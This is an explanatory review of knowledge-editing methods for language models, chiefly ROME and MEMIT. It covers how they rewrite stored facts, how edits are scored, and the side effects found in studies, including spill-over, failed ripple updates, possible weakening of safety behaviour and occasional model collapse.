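# Side effects of knowledge editing on language model safety and general behavior

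## What is knowledge editing, and what should an edit leave unchanged?

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes what a trained language model outputs about a specific fact without retraining the whole model. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it learns about the world. An editing method changes a small part of those weights, or adds a component that overrides them, so that one answer changes and, ideally, everything unrelated stays the same.

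### Why a model's facts go out of date

A language model's training data ends on a date called the knowledge cutoff and doesn't cover later events. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 as the end of the training data for a model released on September 1, 2026, so even a new model starts a few months out of date. The gap then widens because, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out, developers rarely make major updates to a model between releases. *LLMLagBench* illustrates the risk with a model that bases health recommendations on medical knowledge that has since been overturned.

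Users cannot easily spot outdated answers, because models give them as fluently and confidently as correct ones. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models time-stamped questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose data ended in September 2022, named Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. Detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty, or on internal signs of correctness, scored between 0.49 and 0.57 at finding outdated facts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

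Retraining a large model to correct its knowledge is expensive. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of new examples, costs less but tends to disturb knowledge unrelated to those examples. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on one new fact at a time. The model learned the new fact every time, but then got nearly 90% of the test questions about neighboring subjects wrong.

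A developer of a chat model has another reason to want a narrower method. The model has already been trained in how to behave, and the developer has tested the result. Those tests would still hold if a method could correct the name of a football coach and change nothing else. Editing methods are meant to do roughly this, with little computation. ROME, introduced by Meng and colleagues, needs one example of the new fact and changes a single matrix. Each edit to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

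### What an edit changes

Most editing research treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, giving (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome). After Meng and colleagues made this edit with ROME, the model gave Rome as the tower's location and also placed the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica. The triple is a narrow format, and an event, for example, takes several questions and answers to specify.

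To see where such a change goes, one needs the outline of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a hidden state, a long list of numbers. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds two things to each hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward layer, which many papers call an MLP, works on one token at a time: it multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If *h* is a token's hidden state on the way into a layer, the state on the way out is

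*h* + *a* + *m*,

where *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the model reads its prediction of the next token from the final token's hidden state.

An edit can have side effects because the sum carries a change to *m* in one layer into every layer above it. The same matrices also process every token of every text, whether the text is about Paris or about making explosives. Nothing in the architecture limits the effect of a rewritten matrix to one fact, so the editing method has to do so.

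### The families of methods

Locate-and-edit methods pick the layers that seem to store a fact and directly compute a change to their weights. Examples include ROME, its successor MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts at once, and the later AlphaEdit. Learned editors use a second network trained to produce the weight change. The best known, MEND, transforms the change that fine-tuning would make into a more targeted one. Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact as usual but keeps each weight within a small fixed distance of its original value.

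Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store edits separately, in added parameters or an external memory. *WISE* (2024) describes a side memory for edits, and GRACE attaches a lookup table to one layer. SERAC stores a list of edits, uses a classifier to check whether a question concerns any of them, and if so, answers with a separate model. Retrieval and in-context editing put the new fact into the prompt. IKE, for example, adds a few demonstrations of how to use the fact.

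*Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang et al., 2024), a survey of the problems with knowledge editing, divides methods mainly into those that modify the model's parameters and those that preserve them. The distinction matters for side effects because only methods that modify parameters can damage the model's weights. Most of the evidence concerns ROME and MEMIT, the methods on which most later locate-and-edit work builds.

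### How researchers score an edit

Four criteria have become usual. The table applies each to the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

| Criterion | What it checks | Test question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The edited prompt gives the new answer | The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of … | Rome |
| Generalization | Paraphrases give it too | Where would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
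| Locality | Unrelated answers stay the same | In which city is the Louvre? | Paris |
| Portability | Facts that follow from the edit change too | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy |

Some papers write "reliability" for efficacy and "specificity" for locality. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added portability after the other measures were in use, because paraphrase tests often changed only a few words. In its example, an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the model should then place his student years in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. This test was much harder than the older ones. After edits with ROME, GPT-J gave the new answer to about 99% of edited prompts and 95% of paraphrases, but it correctly answered only 51% of the questions that needed one further step. *Revisiting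 Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that many studies still leave portability out.

Most of the edits come from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, which has 21,919 records of deliberately false facts. They wanted statements that a model would not have seen in training and would assign a low probability, so that an edit could not succeed just by strengthening an answer the model already partly favored. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbors, in this case other organizations with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. Neighbors are included because their internal representations are close to the subject's, so facts about them are the most likely to change by accident.

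ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset that researchers adapted for editing. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, every fact is true. A sample record sets the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service to 1958, and its locality question is an unrelated one about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended.

The measured side effects of an edit depend heavily on the choice of locality questions. On ZsRE, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL seemed to have almost no side effects, with accuracy on the unrelated questions going from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact's neighbors, fine-tuning the same model cut the score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues concluded that the ZsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because a question drawn at random from all possible facts is seldom closely related to the edit. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025)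 reports the same problem with locality questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Most methods scored about the same as the unedited model on MMLU, while a purpose-built set of questions revealed differences between them.

Papers also score locality differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Under CounterFact's original rule, a neighbor passes if the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer. Even the unedited GPT-J scores only 83.0% by this rule, and ROME lowers the score to 78.9%. Yao and colleagues instead count how often the answer stays the same as before the edit, and report 93.6% for ROME on the same model and dataset. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) counts matching tokens, and *ALOE* (2026) compares whole generated answers with those of the unedited model.

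A score also depends on how many edits the model has had. Single editing changes one fact. Batch editing changes many facts with one weight update. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one, and each step may itself be a batch. Yao and colleagues describe the field's default procedure as making one edit, testing the model, and undoing the edit before moving to the next record. An average over thousands of records can therefore describe thousands of models with one edit each, rather than a deployed model that keeps all its updates.

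### What safety training adds, and how researchers measure it

A model trained only to predict text will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would continue a recipe. Developers therefore train chat models further, on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. Part of this is safety training, which aims to keep models from following malicious instructions or producing unsafe output (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*). The resulting behaviors are stored in the model's weights, as facts are. The most important ones here are refusing harmful requests, showing less prejudice when writing about groups of people, and being less likely to repeat falsehoods.

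Researchers measure refusals by asking the model a list of harmful questions and calculating the share it answers unsafely. Papers usually call this unsafe-answer rate the attack success rate. A model that refuses everything would also have a low rate, so careful studies test for excessive refusal too. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), which includes a version of Llama-2 edited with ROME, reports harmful answers alongside separate tests of excessive caution and general usefulness. Bias tests typically check whether answers change with the group of people a question mentions, or whether the model relies on a stereotype when the question is ambiguous. Researchers commonly test truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

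Researchers test general abilities mainly with MMLU, whose questions range from school subjects to law and medicine. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used MMLU along with tests of arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. Their only safety tests were TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. They scored ToxiGen by whether the model correctly classified statements as toxic or harmless. Neither test measures refusal, so a model could keep the same scores on both and still start answering requests it used to refuse.

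### Value-neutral edits

An edit is value-neutral if it changes the target fact and what follows from it, but leaves the model's refusals, bias, honesty and weighing of evidence unchanged. The term describes an edit's effects, not its content. For example, an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome has no dangerous, prejudiced or moral content, but it would not be value-neutral if the edited model refused fewer harmful requests.

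Yao and colleagues define locality over all inputs outside the scope of the edit. If the edit changes a fact about the Eiffel Tower, those inputs surely include a request for help with a burglary. But nobody can test every input, and the standard samples contain only factual questions. CounterFact tests whether the model still places other Paris landmarks in Paris, and ZsRE tests a trivia question. An edited model that answered all of these as before would get a perfect locality score even if it complied with every harmful request.

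The sample can miss factual side effects too. Hsueh and colleagues describe an edit that changes the Louvre's location from Paris to London. The edited model may become more likely to mention Big Ben when it discusses the museum, and a test with questions only about other subjects will not detect this.

Testing for value-neutrality therefore means giving the same model the same refusal, bias and truthfulness tests before and after the edit. A score may change because the change to the weights damaged the model in a general way, as random noise of the same size might have done, or because the content of the edit spread to other topics. The test itself may also have produced the difference, for example by repeating the edited statement just before an unrelated question. An ability test such as MMLU helps to separate these explanations. General damage is the likely cause if refusals and MMLU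 scores fall together, but a much weaker explanation if only refusals fall.

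## How do ROME and MEMIT write a fact into the weights?

ROME picks a layer, finds the vector that represents the subject there, and finds a second vector that makes the model give the new answer. It then rewrites one matrix so that the first vector produces the second. Meng and colleagues built ROME to test a theory about where models store facts, and they warned that ROME was not a practical method for large-scale updates. MEMIT extends ROME's procedure to thousands of facts and several layers.

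### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much each internal state contributes to a correct answer. The model runs three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, it predicts Seattle, and the researcher records every hidden state. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of Seattle. The third run keeps the noise but restores one recorded state, at one token and one layer. If the probability of Seattle recovers, that state carried information the answer depends on.

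Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. States at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the prediction is read from there. The effect at the subject was new, and it came mostly from feed-forward layers. Restoring their outputs recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. ROME therefore edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48, close to the center of the effect.

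Tracing locates facts less precisely than this choice suggests. The 6.6 points come from restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten adjacent layers together, since restoring one alone had almost no effect. Some facts also differ from the average. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", but ROME always edits at the subject's last token, which here is "Electric".

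### Finding the key and the new value

ROME changes only W, the second of the two matrices in a feed-forward layer. The vector that enters W is the key, k, and the output, Wk, is the value. Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which one matrix stores many key-value pairs by approximately satisfying Wk = v for all of them. Ordinary text produces far more distinct keys than W has independent directions, so the keys overlap.

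To get the subject's key, k*, ROME runs the model on the subject after each of twenty short random texts and averages the keys at the subject's last token. Averaging makes the key less dependent on any one context. Without the random texts, the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

These models process text from left to right, so at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" the model has not yet processed "is located in". The key represents the tower, and the new value must encode both the relation and the object. Any text that names the tower can therefore retrieve the new value, whatever follows the name. A prompt that mentions Rome and leaves its famous tower to be named doesn't produce this key. For the same reason, as Meng and colleagues point out, a statement and its reversal need two separate edits.

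ROME finds the new value, v*, by gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. Up to twenty steps adjust only the vector that the layer outputs at the subject's last token. The procedure minimizes two penalties. The first is low when the model gives the new object, Rome, a high probability after the edited prompt. The second grows as the model's predictions for "Eiffel Tower is a" move away from its original ones, which discourages the edit from changing what kind of thing the model takes the tower to be. Constrained fine-tuning caused such a change in GPT-2 XL, which wrote about Liberty Island as a university campus after an edit moved the island to Scotland. Both penalties concern only the edited subject, so protection for every other subject has to come from the way ROME changes W.

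### The rank-one update

The new matrix, Ŵ, must satisfy Ŵk* = v*. Many matrices do, and ROME takes the one with the smallest total squared error on the pairs already stored. Assuming that W was already the best fit to those pairs, the answer is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The numerator of Λ, v* − Wk*, is the difference between the target output for the subject and W's current output, and it sets the direction of the change. Multiplying the row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ by a key gives a single number, which determines how strongly that key triggers the change. The denominator of Λ is this number for k* itself, so dividing by it gives the subject exactly the full change. The update is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

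C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, so it captures the directions in which keys commonly point. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of those directions, so the edit responds mainly to what is unusual about the subject's key. The pairs stored in W are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys, collected by running the model on randomly chosen Wikipedia articles.

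For any other key k′, the formula implies that the output moves by

(v* − Wk*) × ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk′) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The edit thus applies the same change for every key, scaled by how much that key overlaps with the subject's key after the correction by C. The scale is 1 for the subject's own key and 0 for a key with no overlap. This is the only source of side effects at the edited layer.

### A two-dimensional example

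Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the effect. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is k* = (1, 0), and the edit should make its output v* = (1, 1), so the gap is (0, 1). An unrelated key is k′ = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose first that C is also the identity, meaning no direction is more common than another. Then C⁻¹k* = (1, 0), and its dot product with k′ is 0.6. The output for k′ therefore shifts by (0, 0.6), which is 60% of the edit, even though k′ is unrelated to it.

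Now suppose that ordinary text produces k′ very often, so that C = k′k′ᵀ + 0.1 I, where I is the identity. Then C⁻¹k* ≈ (6.73, −4.36). Its product with k* is 6.73, but its product with k′ is only 0.55 because the negative second entry cancels most of the overlap. The shift for k′ falls to about (0, 0.08), so the correction removes most, but not all, of the side effect.

A third key, k″ = (0.8, −0.6), illustrates the drawback of the correction. It is at right angles to k′, so it points in a direction that keys from ordinary text seldom take.

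| | Shift for the subject, k* | Shift for the common key, k′ | Shift for the rare key, k″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is the identity | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.8) |
| C = k′k′ᵀ + 0.1 I | (0, 1) | (0, 0.08) | (0, 1.19) |

The rare key now receives more of the edit than the subject does, because the least-squares solution minimizes the average error over ordinary text, and an error on a rare key adds little to that average. For ROME, the ordinary text is Wikipedia. A request for help with a crime, formatted as a chat message, looks quite unlike an encyclopedia article. C gives its keys little protection if they point in directions that are rare on Wikipedia, but we can't tell from the algebra whether they do.

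Keys for different subjects do overlap in real models. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys overlap with those of CounterFact subjects in Llama-2, using the same C-corrected measure. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe". For the BMW Z3, it was a rally report that ended with a Toyota Celica. By the formula above, an edit to Jordan also shifts the output for the Kobe passage. The size of the shift is less clear, because the paper gives raw overlaps for these pairs. These would have to be divided by the subject's overlap with itself to get the share of the edit that carries over to the other passage.

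An edit can leak to another basketball player and still fail when its own subject is given another name. In the same measurements, Yan and colleagues rephrased subjects' names, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia". The overlap with the original key generally fell from 1.0 to below 0.4, and ROME's success rate fell with it, from 100% to about 61%.

### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

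ROME writes one fact at a time, and repeating it soon causes trouble. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied it repeatedly to GPT-J and found that it worked well for up to 10 facts but was already degrading at 32. Their alternative, MEMIT, computes one change for the whole batch:

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K are the keys of the edited subjects. Each column of R is the difference between the desired and current outputs for one subject. The product RKᵀ associates each correction with its key. The inverse compensates for overlap with ordinary text (through C₀) and among the edited subjects (through KKᵀ). C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by λ, which sets how heavily old associations count relative to new ones, and λ was 15,000 for GPT-J.

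ROME forces the new output to be exactly right. MEMIT minimizes a total error over old and new pairs, so it may write a fact incompletely. In the two-dimensional example, with the second version of C and λ = 1, MEMIT would write 87% of the change for the subject, and the shift for k′ would drop from 0.081 to 0.071. With λ = 10, the figures would be 40% and 0.033. The ratio between the two stays the same, so for a single fact a larger λ makes the edit weaker without making it more selective. Experiments on GPT-J show the same kind of trade-off for batches, with locality and fluency improving steadily as λ rose, while efficacy and generalization fell.

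MEMIT also spreads each edit over a range of layers, which in GPT-J runs from layer 3 to layer 8. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a change to the hidden state after layer 8 that makes the model give the new object. It then works upward from layer 3, whose weight change is meant to produce one sixth of that correction. Because this alters the keys in every layer above, MEMIT reruns the model before assigning one fifth of the remaining correction to layer 4. It continues this way up to layer 8, which gets whatever is left, so each layer contributes about the same amount. Meng and colleagues chose this design because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. The total correction can still be large. On GPT-J, they capped it at three quarters of the length of the original hidden state.

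The table gives their results for 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, in percent.

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Each test checks which of two answers has the higher probability, so ROME's scores near 50 are at chance level. MEMIT wrote nearly all the facts and lost about ten points of locality. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, locality fell by a similar amount, from 81.6 to 70.8. With 10,000 true facts from ZsRE, accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%, but those questions had already proved insensitive to damage. For comparison, a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL lowered locality on CounterFact from 78.1 to 75.4.

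In 2022, MEMIT could handle about a hundred times as many edits as other methods. It remains a reference point, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it as the representative locate-and-edit method. AlphaEdit and other later methods add constraints to much the same update. The original experiments used GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which are text predictors without safety training, so the locality scores don't show how editing affects refusals.

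### Does the edit go where the fact is?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their theory of how models store facts. When they tried ROME at different tokens and layers, edits generalized best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects. The MEMIT experiments gave similar evidence, since edits to late feed-forward layers or to attention worked considerably worse.

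Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at several layers from the first to the last. Edits were no more successful at layers where a fact's tracing effect was stronger, although they should be if tracing shows where the fact is stored. At layer 6, their default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, but edits inside the range still changed them.

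Across Hase and colleagues' tests, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success, and that maximum came from an artificial task that used the same noised input as tracing itself. ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which could have left tracing little to predict. But the results were similar when they scored paraphrases and neighbors, and when they used MEMIT or fine-tuning. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, where the location of the stored fact should matter more.

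They propose that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Yan and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the algebra: ROME adds a new pair to W that outweighs the old fact, but leaves the old pairs in place.

If a fact is this easy to override, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that rank-one fact edits should exist in many middle feed-forward layers, whether or not those layers recall the fact. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) edited a model's internal representations instead of its weights, and found a case in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the whole model for the target behavior.

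Tracing remains useful as a rough guide. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the same site, early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token, in four models. Two were Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, and the other two fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with that site but didn't match it exactly, so they chose their layers by testing edits. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with identifying the token and the type of layer to edit.

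Tracing does much worse at identifying a single layer. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports a peak at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt is worded. In *Moir* (2026), the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so a layer chosen on the base model may be the wrong one for the chat model. On WikiBio, a dataset of biographical facts, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* found that edits at layers picked by tracing were less accurate than edits at the best fixed layer found by trial (0.69 versus 0.83 on GPT-2 XL, and 0.68 versus 0.85 on Gemma3-12B). Tracing remains common, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used it to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B.

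ROME can change an answer by editing a layer where tracing finds little of the fact, and its formula has no step that removes the old association. This is evidence against calling ROME surgical, as Yan and colleagues and others do, if the word means that the method finds the stored fact and replaces it.

If "surgical" means only that an edit changes little else, the dispute over localization doesn't settle whether an edit is surgical. Side effects depend on the overlap between keys, the size of the change, and what later layers do with it. An override in the "wrong" layer could therefore have few side effects if its key overlapped with few others. Editing the right layer could still cause many, because the same matrix processes every other text. A causal trace doesn't show any of these factors, so a claim that an edit is surgical in this sense has to rest on tests of the edited model's behavior.

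## What else does a single edit change?

A single edit with ROME or MEMIT leaves most unrelated answers alone, but it often disturbs other facts about the same subject and fails to update many facts that should change with the edited one. In rare cases, at most about four in a thousand, one ROME edit has wrecked the whole model, mainly because of a discrepancy between ROME's formula and its code.

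### Spill-over follows the subject

CounterFact's neighbor prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they don't test whether mentioning it affects the model's answers to unrelated prompts. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small version of GPT-2 so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When they mentioned the Louvre before unrelated prompts, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call this problem "loud facts".

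CounterFact+ measures this by putting the edited statement in front of every neighbor prompt. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The new prompt contains this edited statement, followed by a question about Montesquieu's native language. The table gives the percentage of neighbor prompts for which the true answer remained more probable than the edit's new answer.

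| | GPT-J, standard | GPT-J, CounterFact+ | GPT-2 XL, standard | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 | 78 | 52 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT, one edit | 82 | 40 | 77 | 32 |

The unedited GPT-J also loses 20 points, so part of the drop comes from the test. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect recency bias, a model's tendency to repeat text that appeared recently in its prompt. It is therefore fairer to compare the edited models with the unedited one on the same prompts. On GPT-J, ROME then scores 30 points lower, MEMIT 23 and constrained fine-tuning 9, whereas on the standard prompts all three are within 4 points of the unedited model.

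They also compared the probabilities that the edited and unedited models gave every possible next token on identical prompts. For GPT-J, adding the edited statement to the prompt made the difference between the models about five times larger with ROME and eleven times larger with MEMIT, but less than twice as large with fine-tuning. Recency bias can't easily explain these increases because it affects both models.

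ROME's formula suggests that naming the subject triggers the full edit, and attention can then carry the edit forward into later text. An ordinary conversation about the Louvre would also trigger the edit, but it would seldom repeat the edit word for word just before an unrelated question. CounterFact+ does exactly that, so it is probably close to a worst case.

Nobody has a full list of the facts that an edit to a real model might disturb. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained six small models with GPT-2's architecture on an artificial world of 200 entities and 50 relations. Each fact was a three-token sentence made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Before any edit, the models recalled about 99% of the facts. After a ROME edit, they still recalled at least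 99% of the facts with the same relation but a different subject, but only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject, depending on the model.

CounterFact's neighbors belong to the safe group because they share the edit's relation but have different subjects. Even if CounterFact tested facts about the same subject, its scoring rule would miss much of the damage, because it only requires the right answer to remain more probable than the edit's new object. In one 12-layer model, 82% of same-subject facts passed this test, but the model gave the right answer for only 25%. For most of the lost facts, the model gave an answer that was neither the old one nor the one in the edit.

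In all six models, the same-subject facts that changed had relations more similar to the edited one, on average, than the facts that stayed the same. In the artificial worlds where, as in reality, a few entities have most of the links, editing a subject with more links also tended to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.82 to 0.94). Part of this correlation arises because a subject with more facts has more facts that an edit can damage. Takahashi and colleagues add that facts with "distorted" representations are more vulnerable, but they calculate distortion from how far the edit moves the model's internal state for the answer, so this finding is close to circular.

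These percentages may not carry over to large models, which process names of several tokens in varied contexts, but the underlying cause seems to. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to write two facts into GPT-J. When both facts concerned the same subject, their keys were nearly identical (a cosine similarity close to 1), and the second edit often undid the first. For example, changing James's citizenship after changing his team may undo the team edit. This interference appeared only with locate-and-edit methods. CounterFact is unlikely to expose it because the dataset averages only 1.1 records per subject.

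### Facts that should change but don't

If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 5,000 edits and extends the idea of portability to several kinds of consequence. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The tests then cover:

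| What the test covers | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical implication | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Yes |
| A fact about the new object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| A description that leads to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Another name for the subject | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
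| Other correct answers to the same question | Is Tyka Nelson still his sibling? | No |
| Other relations of the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually inserted the new fact but did poorly on most of these criteria. Results were better on larger models, and edits to frequently mentioned entities led to more logical errors. A simple baseline that put the new fact in the prompt scored best but still left much room for improvement.

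The way ROME and MEMIT write a fact explains several of these failures. The question about Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the text doesn't produce his key. To retrieve the new value, the model would have to work out that the founder is Prince before the edited layer. The question about Carminowe's siblings starts from a different subject than the edit. When the new fact is in the prompt instead, the model can combine it with anything else it reads or recalls.

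Even the edited fact becomes unreliable in ordinary conversation. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) edited Llama-2-7B-chat and checked whether its generated text contained the new answer. They compared ROME and MEMIT with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt. The table gives success rates on CounterFact, in percent.

| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT | IKE |
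|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt itself | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| A paraphrase | 74.7 | 78.2 | 98.0 |
| The edited prompt after a Wikipedia text about the subject | 55.7 | 81.2 | 93.2 |
| The same, with a pronoun in place of the subject | 21.3 | 39.6 | 83.5 |
| The user raises doubts | 16.9 | 24.2 | 1.3 |

The last row has the most dramatic figure for ROME, but it is weak evidence against weight edits in particular. IKE falls further, to 1.3%, so models abandon a fact given in the prompt even more easily when a user doubts it. Chat models tend to yield when a user objects, and one of the two prompts that Ma and colleagues used to raise doubts also suggests the original answer. After ROME edits, the model returned to that answer in 40.7% of cases, and in some of those it may just have been agreeing with the user. The result also varies by model. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 kept the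 edited answer in 44.8% of cases after ROME edits.

The context and pronoun rows are more informative about weight edits. IKE holds up fairly well in both, while ROME loses close to half of its facts when a relevant text comes first and nearly four fifths when a pronoun replaces the name. A question about "he" or "it" doesn't contain the name that triggers ROME's edit. Although Ma and colleagues had removed the old answer from the Wikipedia texts, ROME's model still produced it 34.9% of the time when the question used a pronoun.

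They also had GPT-4 play a user who discusses topics related to the edited fact without stating it, in 50 conversations with models that MEMIT had successfully edited. In 38% of them, the model dropped the new answer and returned to the old one. One model first accepted Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*, then described him as a biologist and contradicted itself. Human annotators found made-up claims in 78% of the conversations, including one that the United Kingdom borders China. The unedited model would surely have made up some claims too, so the edit can't account for the whole 78%.

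Well-known subjects were again the hardest to edit. On paraphrased prompts, ROME's success for the subjects with the most links in a knowledge graph was about 21 points below its average. CounterFact and ZsRE consist largely of obscure subjects, so their scores probably overstate how well an editor would update facts people ask about.

### When one edit breaks the model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, found that a single ROME edit can destroy a model's ability to write. They applied each CounterFact record as a separate edit, then measured the edited model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts text, on 50 ordinary sentences. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. At 1,000, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely tokens. Of the 21,919 records, 77 caused collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in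 Llama-2-7B.

The worst edit to GPT-J raised perplexity from 50 to about 184,000. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero, and scores on two multiple-choice tests of common sense dropped almost to chance. The edits look harmless. One changes Canada's membership from NATO to FIFA, and another names Elon Musk as the buyer of Twitter.

Locality scores can miss even severe damage to a model. An edit that made Microsoft the manufacturer of Apple's Motion software raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity above 6,000, yet the locality score was perfect. Another edit, which placed Vanderbilt University in Toronto, scored zero on locality but left the model undamaged.

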